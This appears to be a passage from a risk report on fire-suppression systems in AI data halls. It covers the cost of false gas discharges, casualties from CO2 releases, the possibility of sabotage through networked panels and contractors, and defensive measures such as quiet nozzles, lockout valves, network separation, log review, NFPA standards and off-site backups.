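Replacing the processors in an AI hall costs far more than losing a day of their use. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each processor, a ten-hour outage of 16,000 processors costs $320,000. Replacing them all at an assumed $30,000 each costs $480 million, or 1,500 times as much. The outage figure leaves out penalties and the cost of angering customers, but no plausible figure for those would make up the difference. A large operator could tolerate a discharge that only interrupts an AI hall, but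 might not be able to tolerate one that leads to widespread overheating.

More money is at stake each year because the value of each hall is rising. De Hart and Mushrow (2025), in *Lessons for Data Centers in Honor of Fire Prevention Week’s 100th Anniversary*, cite market research estimating that spending on data centers rose 51% in 2024 to $455 billion. They argue that fire protection has not kept pace, but both work for KiddeFenwal, which sells gas suppression systems, so they have a commercial interest in that conclusion.

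Some owners could not replace their hardware at a reasonable price. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that these sites held Yandex's three supercomputers, built with American chips that Russia cannot easily buy again. Nasdaq, by contrast, could import replacement servers in 2018.

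### The danger to staff

The worst documented harm from a needless release was to people, so a risk assessment that covers only equipment would miss it. In the Seoul accident, 123 cylinders emptied into the basement. Yoo reports three deaths, one serious injury and 17 minor injuries. Shin & Kim mention two deaths, which matches the first reports and may leave out the person who died in the hospital two days later.

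Lim reports in *Seoul City Warns of Carbon Dioxide Fire Extinguishing System Gas Leak Accidents* that six accidental releases of carbon dioxide in the city killed four people and injured 25 from 2018 to March 2022. By Yoo's count, 21 of those 29 casualties came from the 2021 accident. Four of the six releases came from negligence, such as mistakes during inspections. People are therefore most likely to be near the equipment when a mistake can release the gas.

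Carbon dioxide is poisonous at the concentrations that put out a fire, which makes it much more dangerous than the gases normally used in compute halls. The Seoul deaths are therefore a poor guide to the risk of an ordinary clean agent release. They are directly relevant to sites that have carbon dioxide in generator or electrical rooms, and they show how quickly a release can overwhelm people in a basement.

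A clean agent release can also hurt people if the warning fails, if someone is trapped or injured, or if the system releases more gas than designed. These conditions are rare in accidental releases. An intruder who had tampered with the protection might have affected the warnings too, so operators cannot rely on a site's usual safety record when they assess a deliberate release. Few people work inside most halls, which lowers the number at risk, but a technician may be alone there.

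### The case for concern

Data centers contain many connected systems that control power, cooling and safety. In January 2018, weeks after Triton became public, Andrew Howard of the security firm Kudelski Security argued that these systems offered another way into data centers. Howard also said that an attack on shared safety equipment could harm every tenant in a building (Korolov, 2018, *Attackers have a new way to damage data center infrastructure*). Many customers lost drives in the accidental 2014 discharge in Sydney, which supports the point about tenants.

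Research by the security company Claroty suggests that much of this equipment is poorly protected. Its *State of CPS Security* covers more than 750,000 pieces of data center infrastructure. A Russian-language article on the research, *Не нужно ломать сервер — хватит системы охлаждения. Найдено слабое место дата-центров* (Antipov, 2026), reports that nearly 90% of data center building management systems communicate without encryption or authentication. Claroty sells protection for such systems, and its customers may not be typical. More importantly, the figure is strong evidence of weakness in cooling controls but little evidence of whether anyone could order a gas release, because a building management system is not a releasing panel.

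Attackers have recently disrupted cooling in many buildings at once. *French Supermarket Cyberattack Exposes Potential Risks for U.S. Grocers* (Bosch, 2026) reports that an attack in October 2026 disrupted refrigeration at about 700 French supermarkets. Dataminr's *Expanded Refrigeration Control System Attacks* (2026) reports that similar attacks had struck supermarkets elsewhere in Europe by early November. Supermarkets have weaker security and less skilled technical staff than large data centers. But both buy building controls from specialist suppliers, and when many buildings share a weakness, an attacker can prepare once and attack them all.

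Contractors create a similar link between sites, because one firm may maintain the fire or cooling systems of many data centers and hold keys, passwords and detailed drawings for each. An operator that secures its own staff and computers well can still be exposed through that firm. The 2017 Azure release happened during routine maintenance, which shows how much a contractor's work can affect a hall even when nobody means harm. AI models are also becoming much better at breaking into networks, so attackers may need less time and skill for that part of an operation.

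### The case against

A releasing panel usually takes its readings from detectors wired directly to it, and it can order a discharge without the building's main network. Many panels send alarms to outside systems, but this does not mean they accept commands from them. Where a site has kept to this arrangement, an intruder on the office network cannot simply operate the fire system and would need physical access. Guards, locked doors and cameras are designed to prevent that access, and a person who got past them could do damage in simpler ways. The protection is weaker at sites that have added remote control for convenience, and an operator may not know about every such connection.

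Attacks like Triton also require unusual patience. The intruders at Petro Rabigh spent months on theirs and still failed. Peterson (2026), reviewing Waterfall Security's register in *Number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025*, notes that publicly known cyber incidents with physical effects fell by 25% from 2024 to 2025 and remained very few. However, CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* describes attacks on December 29, 2025, that reached physical equipment in Poland's energy sector, and calls them a significant escalation.

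The best argument against expecting such attacks is that people who want to disrupt data centers have found simpler methods. CEOBS cites a conservative count of 27 wartime attacks on data centers as of October 17, 2026. A day later, someone reportedly attempted arson at a data center in Vilnius, though the target was more likely Starlink satellite equipment. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) says that data centers have protection against intruders but not against drones and missiles.

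These attacks have also done more lasting damage than any known gas release. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, described the damage from the March strikes as moderate but the disruption as extensive. Six months later, AWS said it could not restore data held only in one of its three zones in the Emirates, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Most customers recovered by using backups or copying data that was still accessible.

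Drones are an option mainly for states at war, so this argument applies less to a criminal group or an angry employee. A state that wants to avoid blame might also prefer to trigger the suppression system, because false discharges are common enough that a deliberate one could pass for an accident. But for most data centers in peacetime, bearings, batteries and maintenance errors are much more likely than a saboteur to set off the gas or start a fire. A risk manager can justify most spending on protective systems by those accidents alone, and treat deliberate attack as a reason to check remote connections and contractors' access more closely.

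## Measures that protect equipment from its own safety systems

Operators can make a discharge quieter, make a false one less likely and make the controls harder to tamper with. Many of these measures slow the response to a real fire, so operators have to weigh each one against the risk it reduces. Even with these measures in place, they still need to be able to recover from losing the whole hall.

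### Quieter nozzles

A conventional nozzle turns most of the energy of the escaping gas into sound at its outlet. Siemens sells a quiet nozzle that lowers the pressure in two steps. The gas first expands inside the housing, which contains much of the noise, then passes through a metal mesh and leaves through many small holes. Many small jets make less noise in total than a few large ones, and they shift the sound toward higher frequencies, which disturb hard drives less.

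The reported noise reductions are mostly between 20 and 30 decibels, and a 20-decibel reduction cuts sound pressure tenfold. Healthcare Facilities Today's *Acoustics* gives an average of 20 decibels for acoustic nozzles, and Modern Building Services' *Fire system reduces risk to hard drives* (2012) gives about the same for an early version of the Siemens design. According to Siemens' *“Quiet” Fire Extinguisher Protects Hard Disks* (2016), a conventional nozzle produces around 130 decibels and the quiet one less than 100.

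### Distance and sound-absorbing surfaces

In open air, doubling the distance from a nozzle removes 6 decibels. In a room it removes less, because sound also reaches the drives by bouncing off the walls. A standard formula from room acoustics combines the two:

SPL = L + 10 × log₁₀(1/(4πr²) + 4/A)

L is the nozzle's sound power level, r is the distance from the nozzle in meters, and A is the amount of sound the room absorbs. A equals 0.161 times the room's volume in cubic meters, divided by the reverberation time, the number of seconds a sound takes to fade by 60 decibels. The table applies the formula to a nozzle that produces 130 decibels at 1 meter in open air, placed in a room of 1,000 cubic meters.

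| Distance | Open air | Room with 1.2 s reverberation | Room with 0.6 s reverberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 130 dB | 131 dB | 131 dB |
| 2 m | 124 dB | 128 dB | 126 dB |
| 4 m | 118 dB | 126 dB | 124 dB |

Moving a rack from 2 to 4 meters from the nozzle reduces the noise by 6 decibels outdoors but by less than 2 in the more reverberant room. Siemens says sound-absorbing panels reduce the noise by 3 decibels for each halving of the reverberation time, but they do little close to the nozzle because the direct sound reaches the equipment without hitting them.

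The formula is for a nozzle that radiates sound equally in all directions. A conventional nozzle is much louder in the path of its jet, so its direction and the first few meters of distance affect the noise reaching equipment more than the table shows. Siemens recommends keeping sensitive equipment at least 2 meters from small conventional nozzles, 3 meters from large ones and 1.5 meters from its quiet ones, and never pointing any nozzle straight at a rack.

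### More nozzles and longer discharges

SA Instrumentation & Control's *Fire extinguishing gas system sound issues* (2015), an article from a company that makes gas systems, recommends doubling the number of nozzles or the discharge time. Either change halves the flow through each nozzle, which makes each one 3 decibels quieter if sound power is proportional to flow. On that assumption, doubling the number of nozzles leaves the total noise unchanged, so it mainly helps racks close to a nozzle. A longer discharge reduces the noise everywhere in the hall.

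Siemens advises extending inert gas discharges to 120 seconds wherever possible. The drawback is that the gas reaches full concentration up to a minute later than in a 60-second discharge, while the fire is still burning.

Siemens' product brochure *Sinorix Silent Extinguishing Technology* describes a cylinder valve that holds the flow constant, which removes the noise peak at the start of a discharge. The valve also reduces the pressure surge in the room, so relief vents can be up to 70% smaller.

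Together, these measures can lower the noise at a rack 4 meters from the nozzle in the more reverberant room from about 126 decibels to about 101. A quiet nozzle accounts for 20 decibels of the reduction, doubling the discharge time for 3, and sound-absorbing panels for a little over 2. The resulting level is well below the one at which a typical drive in the laboratory tests lost half its speed, but above the one at which the most sensitive drives slowed down. This estimate is for a single nozzle, and four identical nozzles could raise it by up to 6 decibels.

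A loud siren next to a storage rack could expose it to more noise than a quiet nozzle would, since Siemens gives a range of 90 to 120 decibels for the alarms that gas systems must have. Sirens are therefore worth placing as carefully as nozzles, though they still have to be loud enough to clear the room.

### How good is the evidence for quiet nozzles?

Nozzle manufacturers ran most of the tests. Siemens measured its current design with an outside test institute, and Mission Critical's *Fire Suppression From Johnson Controls* (2018) reports that the testing company UL verified the sound performance of a competing nozzle. These checks make the noise figures more credible, but they do not establish that drives survive the noise.

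For its 2016 study, Siemens exposed 20 new hard drives to recordings of loud and quiet discharges, then repeated the comparison on storage systems in a data center module. The loud recordings caused data loss every time, and the quiet ones damaged no drives. Even if all 20 drives were exposed to the quiet recordings, zero failures is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. The loud recordings also did more harm than the real discharges Siemens described in 2022, in which no drives lost data. Siemens does not explain the difference, which may come from the drives or their distance from the sound.

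A paper by the fire industry trade association FSSA, published by ORR Protection, warns that quiet nozzles "cannot guarantee" against data loss or damage, because drives differ so much in the frequencies that disturb them and nobody can test future models. The paper also suggests acoustic doors for the racks, but only ones that the equipment maker has approved, since homemade doors can block the airflow and overheat the servers.

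Operators can also switch from inert gas to a halocarbon agent. FSSA knew of no reported drive failures from halocarbon agents, but this is weak evidence that they are quieter. SA Instrumentation & Control cites tests in which halon was 10 decibels louder than inert gas, and Siemens rates one common halocarbon agent as noisy, with no quiet nozzle available for it.

Buyers should also specify in the contract how noise is measured. *Acoustic Nozzles to Mitigate Risk in Data Centers* (Buildings, 2018), by a manager at the nozzle maker Johnson Controls, gives more than 145 decibels for some conventional nozzles. That figure is sound power at the source, so it can't be compared with a limit on sound pressure at the racks. A useful specification sets a maximum sound pressure level at the drives in each third-octave band, with every nozzle running, and requires a calculation based on the actual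 room.

### Parking drives before the gas comes

A drive that has parked its head and stopped spinning is not at risk of a head crash. FSSA recommends shutting drives down when the alarm sounds, but acknowledges that many operators refuse because a shutdown interrupts service to their customers.

Parking the drives when the first detector raises an alarm leaves more time, but that alarm is more often false. After the second detector's alarm, Siemens allows at most 30 seconds, which it would use for an emergency save of the storage systems' memory. That is long enough to park a healthy drive, but perhaps not to shut down a busy database cleanly. If a hall has ten first alarms for every discharge, parking the drives at the first alarm causes nine needless interruptions for each useful one. Waiting for the second alarm avoids most of the needless ones.

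Parking the drive heads does not weaken fire protection unless the panel delays the gas discharge until parking finishes. Parking and discharge should therefore run in parallel.

### Preventing false releases

Waiting for a second detector is the usual protection against a false release. The cost depends on how fast the fire grows. Fire engineers often assume that a fire's heat output rises with the square of time. If the first detector responds after three minutes, the second a minute later and the countdown adds 30 seconds, the fire has grown by this factor when the gas starts to flow:

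(4.5 / 3)² = 2.25

The countdown's delay is a minor drawback when a circuit board is smoldering, because the fire is still tiny, but it would be unacceptable for burning fuel. The revisions for the 2025 edition of NFPA 2001, the clean agent standard, permit designers to omit the countdown where a delay would increase the danger to life and property, such as in paint booths and stores of flammable liquids (NFPA, 2024). Without a countdown, a lockout valve must block the gas whenever people are in the room.

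A lockout valve is also useful during maintenance, which is when the Azure release of 2017 happened. A disconnect switch stops the panel's electrical signal from reaching the cylinders, but a lockout valve closes the pipe, so it also protects against a mistake at the cylinders themselves. NFPA requires technicians to disable or remove the actuators, the devices that open the cylinders, before taking cylinders out of their brackets.

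While the gas is isolated, the hall has no automatic gas protection, and maintenance can itself start a fire, so someone has to watch for smoke and be ready to restore the system. The larger danger is forgetting to restore it after the work. Two four-hour jobs a year leave the hall unprotected for eight hours. If someone leaves the valve shut and nobody notices until the next service six months later, the hall is unprotected for about 4,380 hours.

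A supervised valve solves most of this problem because the panel shows a warning for as long as the valve is closed. According to EFCOG's *NFPA 2001, “Standard on Clean Agent Fire Extinguishing Systems, 2018” Review Summary*, a review for contractors at US Department of Energy sites, the standard has required a monthly visual inspection since 2018, which includes checking that the panel has power and shows no fault. This cuts the worst case from six months to one, provided that the inspector acts on the warning.

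### Testing without an accident

Most tests do not require releasing gas. With the cylinders isolated, a technician can set off the detectors and confirm that the panel gives the right warnings, stops the right fans and sends a release signal at the right time. EFCOG notes that acceptance tests must also check how long the fans take to run down and the dampers to close, where the design depends on those times. The people who test the system must know both the standard and the installed equipment.

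ING released real gas into a hall full of running equipment. A test with real gas reveals things that a dry test cannot, such as the noise at the racks and whether the gas reaches every part of the hall. It is best done before the servers arrive, or after the operator has moved the service elsewhere and switched off the drives. In either case, the hall has no gas after the test until someone refills the cylinders or connects a reserve.

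Even a dry test can stop the cooling if the interlocks work as designed. A supervisor should therefore confirm beforehand which fans will stop, how long the servers can run without them and who will restart them. Testing one air handler at a time limits the disturbance but does not show whether all of them stop together, so an occasional full test is still useful.

### Restarting the cooling in stages

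After a discharge, the gas needs to stay in the room for about ten minutes, but the servers may overheat sooner if the air is not moving.

Restarting the ventilation in stages can ease the conflict between keeping the extinguishing gas in the room and cooling the servers. At first, the fans only recirculate the room's air, and the dampers to the outside stay closed to keep the gas in. The dampers open only after someone has confirmed that the fire is out. In the meantime, operators can switch off less important servers to reduce the heat, then bring them back in groups so that the cooling keeps pace.

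Restarting the airflow is most dangerous if there really is a fire, because moving air can spread smoke through the hall and may supply a hot spot with whatever oxygen remains. The restart should therefore wait for a deliberate decision by someone who has temperature and smoke readings from inside the room. A site with no one on duty at night has to choose in advance whether to let the servers shut down, which is safer but slower to recover from, or to automate the first stage and accept the risk.

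### Separating safety systems from building networks

Isolating the releasing panel, which controls the gas, keeps intruders from reprogramming it. According to EFCOG, the 2018 edition of NFPA 2001 added a rule that the building's fire alarm must not affect this panel, whether the alarm is working or has failed. The building alarm must still receive the panel's alarms and fault signals. Together, the two rules describe a sensible arrangement in which the panel sends information to the building alarm but receives no commands from it.

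Fire alarms are increasingly connected to building management networks, and Electrical Contractor's *Cybersecurity and Fire Alarms* considers it naive to expect them to stay separate. A contractor who can see a fault remotely can arrive with the right part. A separated panel may therefore stay faulty for longer, and a real fire could go undetected during that time. Sending status signals out through a one-way link keeps most of the benefit of connection.

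Program changes should require a person at the cabinet. Petro Rabigh's key switches would have ensured this if staff had turned them back, and staff need to do the same with a releasing panel that has a lock or key. The drawback is that every change requires a site visit, even an urgent correction to a panel that is not responding properly to smoke.

Rules for ships come closest to treating a malicious release as a design problem. A draft chapter on marine systems in NFPA (2023) would require more than one action to set off a manual release, with the stated purpose of preventing "accidental or malicious system operation". The extra step takes a few seconds, which matters little next to a 30-second countdown.

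### Logs, alarms and trusted copies

Contractors need access to do their work, and access logs are useful only if someone reads them. In a proposal for NFPA 75, the standard for protecting computer equipment, an engineer from the US Army Corps of Engineers suggests comparing remote access logs with maintenance records at least once a year (NFPA, 2026). With annual checks, an intruder who arrived at a random time would go unnoticed for six months on average. That is too slow, since the two trips at Petro Rabigh were only nine weeks apart. Checking the logs after every contractor visit would take a few minutes and catch most unexplained entries within weeks.

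The Triton malware could also have hidden its tampering by making a disabled safety system look normal to staff, so at least one warning should not depend on the controller. In a data hall, this could be a thermometer or an oxygen meter with its own power and display. For rooms where the gas could reach more dangerous concentrations, NFPA's draft calls for a siren driven by gas pressure instead of electronics. Such sirens work even if the panel's software fails, but they are at the loud end of the range that Siemens gives. A site with hard drives may need to mount the sirens near the exits, away from the storage racks.

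Another check is to compare the program in a controller with a trusted copy kept offline. A mismatch means that someone has changed the program, though often an engineer has just forgotten to update the copy. A compromised controller could report its old program while running a new one. A dry test guards against this because it shows what the panel actually does. An engineer could also save an altered program as the trusted copy, which is less likely if a second person has to approve each new copy.

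These checks slow the response to a fire only if they take the panel out of service. A site can avoid most of that delay by doing them during the regular test, when the gas is already isolated and someone is watching the room.

### What the standards require

The standards divide the subject between them, and none covers all of it.

| Standard | Main requirement relevant here | What remains optional or missing |
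|---|---|---|
| IEC 61511 | Process plants must assess the security risks to each SIS and design it to resist them | Compute halls with ordinary releasing panels are outside its scope |
| IEC 62443 | Owners, installers and makers of industrial control systems each have security duties, including dividing networks into zones | Applies mainly through contracts and regulation |
| NFPA 72, 2025 edition | Networked fire alarms need security gateways, protected ports, prompt updates and formal control of changes | Systems with no network connection or remote upload are exempt |
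| NFPA 75 | A documented risk assessment decides how the standard applies | A cybersecurity chapter is only a proposal |
| NFPA 2001 | Independent release controls, a secured disconnect switch and monthly inspection | Papers on noise and hard drives are background reading |

NFPA 72 has changed the most. Electrical Contractor's *Can't Hack It* explains that the 2022 edition only referred readers to cybersecurity guidance, much of which the 2025 edition made mandatory. Security Business' *Fire Alarm 411* (2026) lists the requirements and warns installers that, after a breach, investigators will look at how they set up and serviced the system. ESA's *Codes and Standards Are Changing for 2024 and 2025* reports that unconnected systems are exempt, which gives owners a good reason not to connect a panel without a clear need.

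The NFPA documents bind an owner only when a state, city or contract adopts them, and Electrical Contractor's *The Winds of Code Change* (2025) notes that many jurisdictions are slow to adopt new editions. Work for the US federal government may already have to follow the 2025 edition of NFPA 72, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *What you need to know about the 2025 edition of NFPA 72*. Elsewhere, an owner can use some of its provisions early if the local authority agrees.

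The largest gap in coverage is in older halls. Draft wording for NFPA 72 (NFPA, 2022) exempts installations that existed or were approved before the new edition took effect, unless a provision states otherwise. EFCOG likewise notes that NFPA 2001 is not retroactive. A hall built in 2015 can therefore legally use a panel that would fail today's rules. The proposed chapter for NFPA 75 would narrow the gap slightly, because it calls for owners of existing sites to base their plans on a cybersecurity risk assessment.

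That approach depends on the quality of the assessment. Lee Kaiser of ORR Protection Systems, in another proposal to NFPA, calls such assessments "often poorly executed". Kaiser would instead apply NFPA 75 to every computer room that exceeds 1,000 square feet, holds 500 kilowatts of equipment, or has a single 30-kilowatt rack. Most AI halls would qualify. Kaiser's employer sells fire protection and would benefit from a wider rule, but a fixed threshold is much harder for an owner to dispute than an assessment.

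NFPA's *Tentative Interim Amendment* (2026), in force since May 5, 2026, limits suppression gas in normally occupied rooms to concentrations that people can tolerate for at least five minutes, unless an approved study shows that they can leave in time. No comparable limit protects drives, so an operator who wants one has to put it in the contract.

### Preparing to lose the hall

A rough calculation shows how little duplicate drives in the same hall help against a discharge. FSSA cites figures from the storage company Backblaze, which lost 1,508 of 116,833 drives in 2017, or about 1.3%. Suppose that two drives hold the same data, that they fail independently at that rate, and that staff replace a failed drive within a week. The yearly chance of losing both is about:

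2 × 1.3% × (1.3% × 7/365) ≈ 1 in 160,000

If the hall also has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a discharge that destroys both drives, the discharge is about 160 times as likely to cause the loss as independent drive failures are. Moving one of the drives into another fire zone would reduce the risk of loss far more than adding a third drive to the same rack, which would hardly change it.

A fire zone is a part of a building with its own fire-resistant walls and, ideally, its own detectors, gas supply and air handlers. With this separation, a gas release in one zone should not shake the drives or stop the fans in the next. An alarm in one zone can still affect another if they share a releasing panel or an interlock, so the annual test should confirm that the other zone keeps running.

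Data centers need copies of their data at another site even if they have fire zones, as the loss of backups in Strasbourg showed. A copy a few miles away survives a fire, and a copy in another region also survives a flood or a drone strike, though sending data farther takes longer and costs more. At least one copy should be inaccessible with the main site's passwords, since an intruder who can tamper with the fire system may also be able to delete files.

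The backup site has to start quickly, and both Nasdaq and ING needed hours. Siemens considers the first smoke alarm the ideal time to hand over, because the main site is still healthy. Handing over is itself risky, as Siemens acknowledges, and tests can reproduce it only in part. Whether it pays depends on how often the first alarm is the start of something serious. If a planned handover interrupts service for 5 minutes and an unplanned one for 10 hours, moving at the first alarm is worthwhile when the chance that a discharge or fire will take down the hall exceeds:

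5 / 600 ≈ 0.8%, or 1 in 120

A site should wait for confirmation before acting on an alarm if its detectors raise several hundred false alarms for each real event, but should act immediately if false alarms are few.

Rehearsals shorten both kinds of handover, but a rehearsal on a quiet Sunday with every system healthy does not closely resemble an accident. In a better rehearsal, staff start the backup site from cold, work without access to the main hall, and run the data checks that took ING and Nasdaq so long. They also keep the service running at the backup site for a full working day, because some faults appear only under normal load.
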